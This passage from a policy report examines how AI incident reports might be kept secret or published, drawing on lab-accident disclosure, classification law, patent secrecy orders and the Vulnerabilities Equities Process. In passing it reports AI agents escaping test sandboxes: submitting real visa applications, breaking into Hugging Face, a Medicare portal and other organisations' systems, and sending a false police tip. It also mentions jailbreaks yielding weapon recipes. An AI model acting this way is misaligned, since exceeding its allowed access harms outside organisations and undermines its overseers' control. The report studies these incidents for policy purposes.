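Some laboratories already publish their accidents. Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* describes several exposures in 2024 at named laboratories in Texas and gives the cause of each. In one, equipment leaked while staff were processing a sample of Mayaro virus. Mayaro isn't on the federal list, so the accident would not have appeared in the federal totals. These laboratories evidently still report accidents when the public can read about them, though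 others might not if the law forced them to publish.

The programme doesn't appear to have tested Sosin's claim, though it could do so with its own data by checking whether laboratories that publish their accidents report fewer of them over time.

### Reforms and the lesson for California

The annual reports are a reform that began in October 2015, when the White House, citing USA Today's work, told federal laboratories to be as open as possible about incidents and set a deadline for a public report with totals. The CDC released the first annual report in June 2016 to improve public understanding of the laboratories' work, according to its *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

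The first report described Dugway only as a federal entity and didn't say what it had shipped. The Army had already published the site, the pathogen and the number of contaminated batches in a summary of its investigation, so leaving them out protected nothing. Beth Willis, who campaigned for laboratory safety near the Army's Fort Detrick in Maryland, told USA Today that such totals were "useless to communities" trying to judge their local laboratories.

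The newspaper had also asked six federal agencies that run laboratories about their own incidents, and five gave at least some information on the day the report came out. The CDC's laboratory staff confirmed to the newspaper that two workers with signs of exposure to Q fever worked at the CDC. Another part of the CDC had withheld the laboratory's name from the report, which said only that it was a federal laboratory.

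Later reforms have mostly given more information to officials. Since December 2022, when a federal laboratory reports a theft, loss or release, HHS has had to notify two congressional committees within 72 hours, including where and how it happened. Within another 14 days, it must explain what it is doing to prevent a repeat. A proposal in Federal Register (2024) would also require laboratories to report discoveries, meaning listed pathogens found where nobody had recorded them. Regulators would learn more, but the public might see only one more annual total.

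California's annual report on AI incidents could easily be just as uninformative. The state office could write that it had reviewed nine incidents, list them by category and add that none had caused mass casualties. That would probably satisfy SB 53, but outsiders still wouldn't know whether the incidents came from nine developers or one, or whether the same kind of safeguard had failed each time.

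The office could also publish the number of developers involved, the number of incidents with each type of cause, and the number that repeated a failure the developer had said it had fixed. None of these figures would reveal a prompt or a method. Readers might still guess which company had the repeat failures, so the office would have to decide how much anonymity such a company should get.

An AI incident repository could also describe each incident in a sentence. The Federal Select Agent Program does this for the security matters it refers to the FBI. The 14 matters it referred in 2024 included a trespasser who never reached the restricted area and a suspected phishing email. These descriptions are more informative than the total, without revealing how to break into a laboratory.

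## Classification and reporting to national security agencies

The secrecy rules for laboratory accidents don't stop a laboratory from publishing reports of its own accidents. Classification is much stricter, and people who leak classified information can go to prison. Classification now matters for AI incidents because in October 2026 the White House told developers to report their incidents to the federal government and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting system.

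### How classification works

The main rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if these four conditions hold.

1. The official has "original classification authority". The President, the Vice President and agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
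3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and vulnerabilities in infrastructure.
4. The official can describe how disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

Information can be classified at three levels. It is "Confidential" if its disclosure could cause damage to national security, "Secret" if the damage could be serious and "Top Secret" if the damage could be exceptionally grave. An official who significantly doubts that information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified.

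Each classified document must identify who classified it, briefly give the reason and show which portions are classified. If the classified part is small, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. In the toxic gas case from the first section, the recipe could go in a classified addendum while the month, the model and the arrest stayed in an unclassified document.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. California's SB 53 has no such ban, even though its exemption could be used for any of those purposes.

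Outsiders will find the ban hard to enforce. People with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the order protects them from retribution, but they are often colleagues of the person who made the decision. A member of the public can ask for a declassification review and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, but the order gives no one a right they can enforce in court.

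When officials classify something, they must also set a date or event that will end the secrecy. The default is 10 years and the usual maximum is 25. For a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, the event could be a retest showing that the developer's fix works.

Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, but agency heads can exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, weaken American cryptology or reveal current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. These exemptions would cover many of the hazardous details in AI incident reports. They normally last until a record is 50 years old, but key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay classified longer.

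### How a developer's report could become classified

A private company's report isn't classified just because it's dangerous. The log in the toxic gas case contains instructions for a chemical weapon, so it might well meet the third and fourth conditions. But a company created the log and holds it, so it doesn't meet the second. The company could publish the log without violating the executive order, although laws against helping attackers might still apply.

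The report could still become classified in at least four ways.

- **An agency classifies its own copy.** Once a developer has sent a report to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government arguably controls that copy. The order doesn't define "control". The developer would probably remain free to publish its original unless it had signed a nondisclosure agreement.
- **The incident happens during government work.** A contractor that thinks it has produced something secret must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.
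- **The report repeats an existing secret.** In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to share assessments with developers as appropriate. An incident report that quoted a secret assessment would inherit its classification.
- **The collection reveals more than its parts.** Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the usual conditions. A database showing which safeguards fail most often could qualify, much as the FBI worried more about the database of chemical plants than about any single plan.

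Classification gives an agency a strong reason to refuse a records request. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains that the first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act relies on the executive order on classification. An agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. If the existence of a record is itself secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record. An agency that did this could not follow the common software security practice of giving each flaw a public number before releasing its details.

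Agencies can withhold an incident report from a journalist without classifying it, because the Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least where a company customarily keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Many voluntary incident reports would probably qualify, so classification is useful mainly for controlling who inside and outside government can handle the material.

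That control can keep information from people who need it during an incident. The engineers who could fix a model may lack clearance, and some may be foreign citizens. State officials, rival developers and hospital staff may also lack clearance. The order lets agency heads disclose classified information to such people in an emergency, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A flaw that seems serious but not yet deadly might not qualify.

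### Nuclear secrets in private hands

The executive order leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because new information becomes secret without anyone deciding to classify it, even if the government doesn't own it.

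Read literally, the definition of restricted data would cover a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home. The government has rarely applied the definition this broadly to private companies. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium, which seems to be the only publicly known case of its kind.

The act has no exception for machine-generated text. If a chatbot produced a correct weapon design, the developer's log would apparently contain restricted data immediately, and the developer would need federal advice before sending the log to California's office. The developer might not know that the log contained restricted data, because someone without access to the secrets can't easily tell a correct design from a wrong one.

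In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, announced a partial solution: a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Government experts prepared a list of warning signs they could share with Anthropic's staff, so the company didn't need the underlying secrets to build the classifier. A clearinghouse could ask for similar lists in other fields and use them to decide which incident reports need a specialist.

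### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the nuclear rule began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that excessive secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

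The Department of Energy obtained a draft and concluded that it contained restricted data. Officials offered to rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine refused, and in March the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes enormous industrial resources. But he thought that the article might help another country build one sooner, and that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could be irreversible.

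Morland and the editors declined security clearances because accepting them would have meant agreeing not to disclose what they learned. As a result, their lawyers could read some filings but not discuss them freely with their clients. An AI developer or researcher who wanted to contest the classification of an incident report could end up in the same position.

The secret was also less secure than the government had believed. During the case, a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The department said it had declassified them by mistake.

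In September Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. *The Madison Press Connection*, a local paper, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The appeal court never ruled, so it is still unclear whether the constitution allows the government to stop a private person from publishing restricted data that they worked out independently.

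The injunction delayed the article by about six months, but the government's lawsuit created an attention hazard. It made the article far more famous than it would otherwise have been and encouraged others to look for the same information. A clearinghouse that sued to suppress a prompt would probably have even less success, because thousands of people could start trying to rediscover the prompt the same day.

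Nobody is publicly known to have built a bomb with the article's help. That is only mildly reassuring about AI incidents, because building a bomb also takes materials and factories that very few governments have. Anyone with an internet connection can use a prompt that makes a popular chatbot misbehave, so the case for suppressing such a prompt may be stronger, even though suppression is less likely to work.

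Congress could write a "born secret" rule for AI that covers, for example, any working instructions for a biological weapon that a model produces. This would close the gap that private ownership creates in the executive order. But developers store enormous numbers of conversations, and a safety researcher could break the law by running a successful test. The rule would also have the constitutional problem that the *Progressive* case left unresolved.

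### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence and other agencies can examine patent applications before publication. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in it. The order normally lasts a year, but agencies can renew it. The inventor can appeal and claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

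| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted data | Patent secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An authorised official, case by case | Congress, in advance | The Patent Office, at an agency's request |
| Does it cover private information? | Only if the government owns or controls it, or had it produced | Yes | Yes, if it is in a patent application |
| When does it end? | On a set date or event, normally within 25 years | When the government declassifies the data | After a year, unless an agency renews it |
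| Does it cover a developer's incident report? | Usually not until the report reaches the government | Yes, if it contains nuclear weapons data | No |

An AI law could borrow the one-year limit and the compensation. The agency would specify a dangerous passage in a report, order the developer not to publish it, and justify renewing the order each year. But such orders would cover only what developers chose or were required to file, and the prospect of an order might make them file less.

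Agencies have also misjudged secrecy orders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device after the NSA reviewed his patent application. The government withdrew it within months, after his university protested and the press covered the case. Davida could object because he knew about the order, but someone whose report an agency has quietly classified may not know there is anything to dispute.

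### The federal channel of late 2026

The federal government had been working with AI companies on safety for months before it demanded incident reports. In August, Tucker (2026) described these safety measures as secret in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, and reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry and an executive order on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised cooperation with the companies over regulation.

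A fairly harmless incident led to the demand for reports. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model found the real form when the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

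The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, announced that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

Anthropic published its own report the same day, confirming several incidents without naming the affected systems. The names could have done little to help an attacker, since the visa form was already public. Anthropic may have wanted to let the affected organisations speak first. A State Department official soon gave the details.

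The Force is largely a national security body. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task of building a reporting system went to Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.)

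The legal basis for the obligation is unclear. According to the White House, the meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require reports from developers of the largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The June 2026 order rules out a mandatory licensing system but doesn't mention incident reports. Developers have strong practical reasons to comply anyway, especially if they want government contracts.

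Civilian and military agencies published more detailed guidance on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The ninth is "Notify Government" and the tenth is "Share Information Publicly". Listing public sharing separately is a good sign, because it means that under the guidance a confidential report does not replace a public one. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer could notify the government and share nothing publicly without breaking any rule.

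The guidance covers fewer events than Michael's system. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The Hugging Face break-in clearly seems to qualify. The toxic gas case would not, because a user deliberately steered the model. It would count as a jailbreak in Michael's system, and a report on it would contain far more hazardous detail than one about the visa applications.

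NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. An agency that received all of this would have much better evidence than California's four required items provide.

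No official statement yet seems to settle who may read the federal reports, whether agencies will classify them, or whether the public will get even annual totals. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance with a list of possible harms and encouraged organisations to adopt it, but didn't address secrecy or publication. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information among areas for future work. Michael could still write a publication rule into the system, which would be easier before the first serious report arrives.

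### Liability and deadlines

Another reason for companies to be cautious is that, as Hoefer observes, a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. In November the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from Emergent, which sells AI software. If the page is accurate, this could encourage companies to be open with regulators. But the Force's request doesn't bind the agencies, and a federal agency's promise not to act wouldn't by itself give a company immunity from private lawsuits or state prosecution.

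Tying any leniency from regulators to how quickly a company reports an incident would help. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), an earlier version of Ortega's paper, would require developers to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. That rule would have saved some days, but not the two months before Anthropic noticed the tip. Leniency could therefore also depend on whether a company had monitored its models properly.

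### When the agency wants to use the flaw

The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If it learns of a flaw in widely used software, it can help the maker fix the flaw or keep it secret and use it for spying. A report sent to the NSA for defensive reasons could therefore help it break into foreign networks.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies state their interests, and a board with members from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security decides whether to tell the product's maker. The policy favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in secrecy. At least once a year, the board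 reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

There is little public evidence about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A later government report put the number disclosed in 2023 at 39, including 10 that the board had previously decided to keep. It didn't give the number still held back, so readers can't work out how often the board chooses secrecy. Percentages also count every flaw equally, though the few that an agency most wants to keep may be the most dangerous.

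The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Many victims hadn't installed the fix. Earlier disclosure might have given them years to do so instead of weeks.

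The NSA sometimes chooses defence over exploitation. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and publicly took credit for the discovery. After Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses to the government in 2026, the NSA also urged operators of sensitive networks to replace vulnerable cryptography faster. But outsiders can't know whether any agency is exploiting those weaknesses while everyone else upgrades.

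The conflict is limited in many AI incidents, because a developer that reports a failure of its own safeguards already knows about the flaw and can repair it even if the NSA keeps quiet. The danger is greater when the flaw also affects someone else. If OpenAI had told only the NSA about the Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, the software's maker would have depended on the NSA to disclose it. A prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards raises the same problem, since an intelligence agency might want to keep it working on foreign models.

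The 2017 rules also have exceptions, including one for agreements with outside parties that limit what an agency may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an attacker's iPhone and did not submit the method for review, saying it had not bought the rights to the technical details. The June 2026 order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers give agencies early access to their models. Depending on their wording, these terms might prevent officials from telling other companies about a flaw they find in a model.

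The June order also creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which will look for software flaws and coordinate fixes. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA all have roles in it. It is separate from an incident clearinghouse, though the two could easily receive the same information. The White House did not specify in the order whether flaws that reach the cybersecurity clearinghouse must go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The 2017 rules for that process were written for software and hardware, so it is even less clear how they would apply to a prompt.

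A simple safeguard would be to require developers to tell every affected company they can identify no later than they tell an intelligence agency. This would prevent the government from keeping the flaw to itself by delaying disclosure. A short delay might be justified in rare cases, such as when investigators are still watching an attack by a foreign spy service, but an official outside the NSA and the Pentagon should approve the delay.

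Another option is to send reports first to a civilian body, most obviously NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Sending reports to a civilian body protects them from operational use only if that body can refuse to pass them on.

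### How much the government classifies unnecessarily

Several official reviews have found that agencies classify too much. In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that the classification system protected too much information and that this made important secrets harder to guard. It estimated that about two million federal employees and another million people in industry could classify information, mostly by applying earlier decisions to new documents.

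The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that security rules encouraged overclassification and kept agencies from sharing information with each other. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. When a congressional subcommittee pressed a senior Pentagon official in 2004, she estimated that about half of classified material was overclassified. Both figures are impressions, and Kean's reflects the particular set of documents he read, but both came from people who had seen the material and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

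Congress responded with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. By then leaks were also in the news, since WikiLeaks had published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The act doesn't seem to have solved over-classification. In 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that shortcomings in the classification system were undermining national security, partly by making it harder to share information with allies and the public.

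Officials overclassify mostly for mundane reasons. An official can lose a career for classifying too little but rarely suffers for classifying too much, although the executive order allows sanctions for both. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general found some overclassified documents in a sample but did not believe officials had meant to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment. If that is typical, the order's ban on classifying for those purposes would prevent only a small part of overclassification.

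Bad or doubtful motives for withholding accident reports do matter, as one case shows. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, arguing that this would reveal military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but contained very little about the secret equipment. A court declined to reopen the case in 2005, partly because even small details about the aircraft might have seemed sensitive during the Cold War. But a judge who had read the report in 1953 could have released the account of the fire and withheld the rest.

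Defenders of classification can fairly reply that some knowledge needs to be classified. A nondisclosure agreement with a university is a weak safeguard for a confirmed way to cause a pandemic, and the Traffic Light Protocol has no penalty for violations. Cleared specialists already have secure buildings and computers, and can compare a weapons recipe with intelligence about who is trying to use one. Classified documents do leak, as WikiLeaks showed, but most of the ones it published had been available to a very large number of people.

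This supports classifying a small part of a few incident reports. In the toxic gas case, a handful of chemists would need the recipe, and it could reasonably go in a classified addendum if disclosing it would add to what an attacker could already find. Classifying the whole report would not protect the recipe any further, and would make it harder to warn the companies whose models might produce the same recipe.

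## What secrecy costs accountability and outside research

The table compares the main ways of withholding information described so far.

| Case | What stays secret | Who decides | Who can still get it | When secrecy ends | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI incident reports | The whole report | The legislature, in advance | Officials the state office chooses | No date | Officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law |
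| Hugging Face break-in | Most agent transcripts | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, for six days | No date | Outsiders can't settle where the two reports differ |
| GAO's chatbot tests | Prompts, plans, which chatbot did what | GAO | Unclear | No date | Readers can't check how much the chatbots helped |
| Software flaws | Technical details | Usually the finder | The software's maker | Often after 90 to 120 days | AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them |
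| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Methods and discovery dates | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the US government | The US government and at least one ally | No date | Rumours and market panic |
| Bird flu papers | Methods and mutations | The journals, on a federal board's advice | Almost nobody, for lack of a system | 2012 | The plan for selective sharing collapsed |
| Redesigned toxins | Sequences and code | The authors, then IBBIS | Approved applicants | When the risk falls, with no set test | No public figures on applications or refusals |
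| Chemical accident scenarios | Online and bulk copies | Congress and two agencies | Anyone, on paper | No date | Few people seem to visit the reading rooms |
| Pathogen laboratory accidents | Individual reports | Congress, in advance | Regulators and Congress | No date | The public couldn't tell which laboratories kept failing |
| Classified information | Anything officials judge damaging to national security | Authorised officials | Cleared people who need it | Normally within 25 years | Officials classify too much |

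Only software security and classification routinely set an end date. In most of the other cases, secrecy lasts until somebody chooses to end it.

### What victims and voters lose

On 23 November 2026, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the OpenAI agent that had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. The agent got in on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The agency took about 36 hours to notice the email. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

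Australians could now see that OpenAI had waited a month and that their own government had also been slow. The dates that revealed this would not help anyone break into a portal. Californians couldn't get the equivalent incident report through a records request, though their legislature could still ask for it.

People who sue also need evidence of what went wrong. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the case about the 1948 bomber crash, a trial court awarded the widows $225,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award because it accepted the Air Force's reasons for withholding the accident report, and the widows then settled for $170,000. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the declassified report later showed that mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had caused the crash.

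The government's best reply is in *Herring v. United States*, the brief the Department of Justice filed to oppose the families' attempt to reopen the case. The Air Force had offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about everything that wasn't classified, and the settlement was about 75% of the original award. So victims can sometimes make a case without the secret document. This would work less well for an AI incident, because the engineers may not know why an agent acted as it did, and the best evidence is often a log.

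### What researchers can do with open records

Researchers with no special access can find patterns in AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose risks that matter to investors.

For half of the 1,901 incidents where company filings from before and after the event could be compared, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as the loss of web traffic at independent Turkish news outlets after Google changed its search algorithms. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

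The filings are meant for investors, so a missing incident doesn't prove that a company was hiding it. But nobody could have measured the gap without the public databases. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, so leaving AI incidents out of filings may remove a reason to prevent harm.

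To do this, the researchers needed the date of each incident, the organisations that supplied or used the system, the kind of harm and who suffered it. They took these details from the databases and the news stories the databases cite, and did not need any dangerous prompts or outputs.

Automated vehicles show what researchers can do with more detailed records. American regulators publish the crash reports they require from operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled records of 2,450 of these crashes and compared 828 of them with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to compare. The reports had no field for crash type, so Jang used an AI model to infer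 it from the operators' written descriptions.

Those descriptions seem to favour the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way based on the descriptions. Some of that difference may be the model's error, but the omissions are clearer. Airbags went off in 112 crashes, and at least 20 of the descriptions didn't mention it. Operators named a police agency elsewhere in the reports of 512 crashes, but at least 237 of the descriptions didn't mention the police.

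Jang could detect this only because the regulator also published fixed fields, such as whether an airbag had gone off. California's form has few fixed fields to check the developer's statement against, so even if the state published every statement, outsiders would find it hard to tell which were misleading.

Incident counts can mislead too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash, so a higher count doesn't show that it is more dangerous. To interpret these counts for chatbots and agents, researchers would need a figure such as the number of conversations or test runs. Developers may consider that figure a trade secret, but it doesn't help an attacker.

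Finding out why an incident happened requires more sensitive material. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), databases built from news stories lack logs of the agents' actions, details of the system and information about its tools. Vetted researchers could study the logs without anyone publishing them.

Delayed access to incident evidence works only if the logs still exist when access is granted. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period could end before anyone recognises a slow attack. A clearinghouse that delays access should therefore require the developer to keep the evidence until then.

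### What other developers miss

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar failures. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

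Learning that test agents could get out was evidently enough for Anthropic to start a search, even without the technical details that OpenAI had withheld. That fact was the most useful part of the disclosure in this case, and one of the safest to publish.

Developers may be able to warn each other privately instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says details of how they use it are unclear. A private message could have alerted Anthropic just as well, but it would probably have missed smaller developers and the companies that run tests for them.

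Users can help find failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People are more likely to report a failure if they have heard of a similar one.

Reporting laws have done little to spread these lessons so far. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements at the time. The brief adds that EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

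### When the company at fault chooses the label

On 28 August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two employees. A tank about 80 feet away could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the record of a 2009 hearing, reports that for nearly three hours Bayer would not confirm to emergency services which chemicals were involved. Officials, who did not know what was in the smoke, told some 40,000 residents to take shelter.

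The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings. During its investigation of a 2008 accident, the board says, Bayer marked about 2,000 pages of documents as "sensitive security information". The label comes from a maritime security law, and no company had used it in a board investigation before. The board cancelled a public briefing planned for 19 March 2009 while it evaluated the claim, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* reported at the time.

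A month later Bayer CropScience's president, William Buckner, admitted to the committee that "legitimate security concerns" were only part of the reason, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The company had also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate. The committee had obtained a document in which Bayer's lawyer told staff to apply the label liberally. At the same hearing, the board's chairman said that operators had bypassed safety systems on the tank that exploded and that managers knew (The Washington Times, 2009), information that was damaging to Bayer but of little use to a terrorist.

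Bayer's position has some merit. Terrorists might well want to know exactly where a plant kept such a chemical, and the plant's own engineers probably understood the danger best. An AI developer will also often be the first to see which part of a log is hazardous. This is a good reason to let companies propose labels, but someone else should decide whether to keep them.

In Bayer's case, nobody was ready to check the company's secrecy labels. The Coast Guard, which rules on such labels, and the safety board both had to accept the company's claims at first, partly because they weren't sure how the rules applied to chemical plants. The Coast Guard said in April that it would clear the information for release. An AI clearinghouse could require its staff to confirm or remove each label by a deadline, and it could publish the number of overdue decisions. It would need a similar check on developers'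 redactions of outside evaluators' reports.

### The mosaic effect

People can sometimes work out a secret by combining public facts that are harmless on their own. Officials often cite this "mosaic effect" when they refuse to release a document that looks innocuous.

The crash reports that Jang studied contain a harmless example of a detail that can be inferred from another field. The form has no field for whether anyone was inside the automated vehicle, but it has one for whether all passengers were wearing seat belts, and one possible answer is that there were no passengers. Jang could therefore tell, for 99.8% of the crashes, whether the vehicle was occupied.

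Operators also fill in the form in different ways. In 456 of the crashes from 2021 to 2024, the operator entered "none" as the type of driver, and 455 of those involved Waymo. Deleting Waymo's name from these reports would barely have hidden it. An AI developer's habits of wording could identify it just as easily in an "anonymised" report.

This kind of detective work takes much less time with AI. Jang used a model to read more than 2,600 crash descriptions, and Allmendinger and colleagues used two models to sort their incidents and thousands of passages from company filings. Teams of people would probably have needed months to do the same work. Someone with bad intentions could use the same methods to match a vague incident report with news stories, software release notes and forum posts.

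Neither study tried to reconstruct a hazardous detail, and identifying a company is usually far easier than working out a weapons recipe. Officials can also easily abuse the mosaic effect to justify secrecy, since almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

A clearinghouse could test for the mosaic effect, in which separate facts can be combined to reveal what was withheld. Before releasing a redacted record, staff could give it to a capable AI model with internet access and ask for the missing part. If the model succeeded, staff could find out which released fact had helped and consider removing it. If the model could do just as well without the record, withholding that fact would add little protection. A failed attempt wouldn't prove the record safe, especially against later models, but it would make a vague appeal to the mosaic effect less convincing.

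### The break-in at CISA

Intruders may also steal a secret that nobody could work out. From 23 to 26 January 2024, one or more of them targeted the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA. CISA (2024) warned chemical plants that the intrusion might have exposed:

- surveys of the chemicals each plant held
- assessments of the plants' security weaknesses
- the plants' security plans
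- personal details of staff and visitors whom the government had checked for terrorist ties
- the names and business contact details of the system's users.

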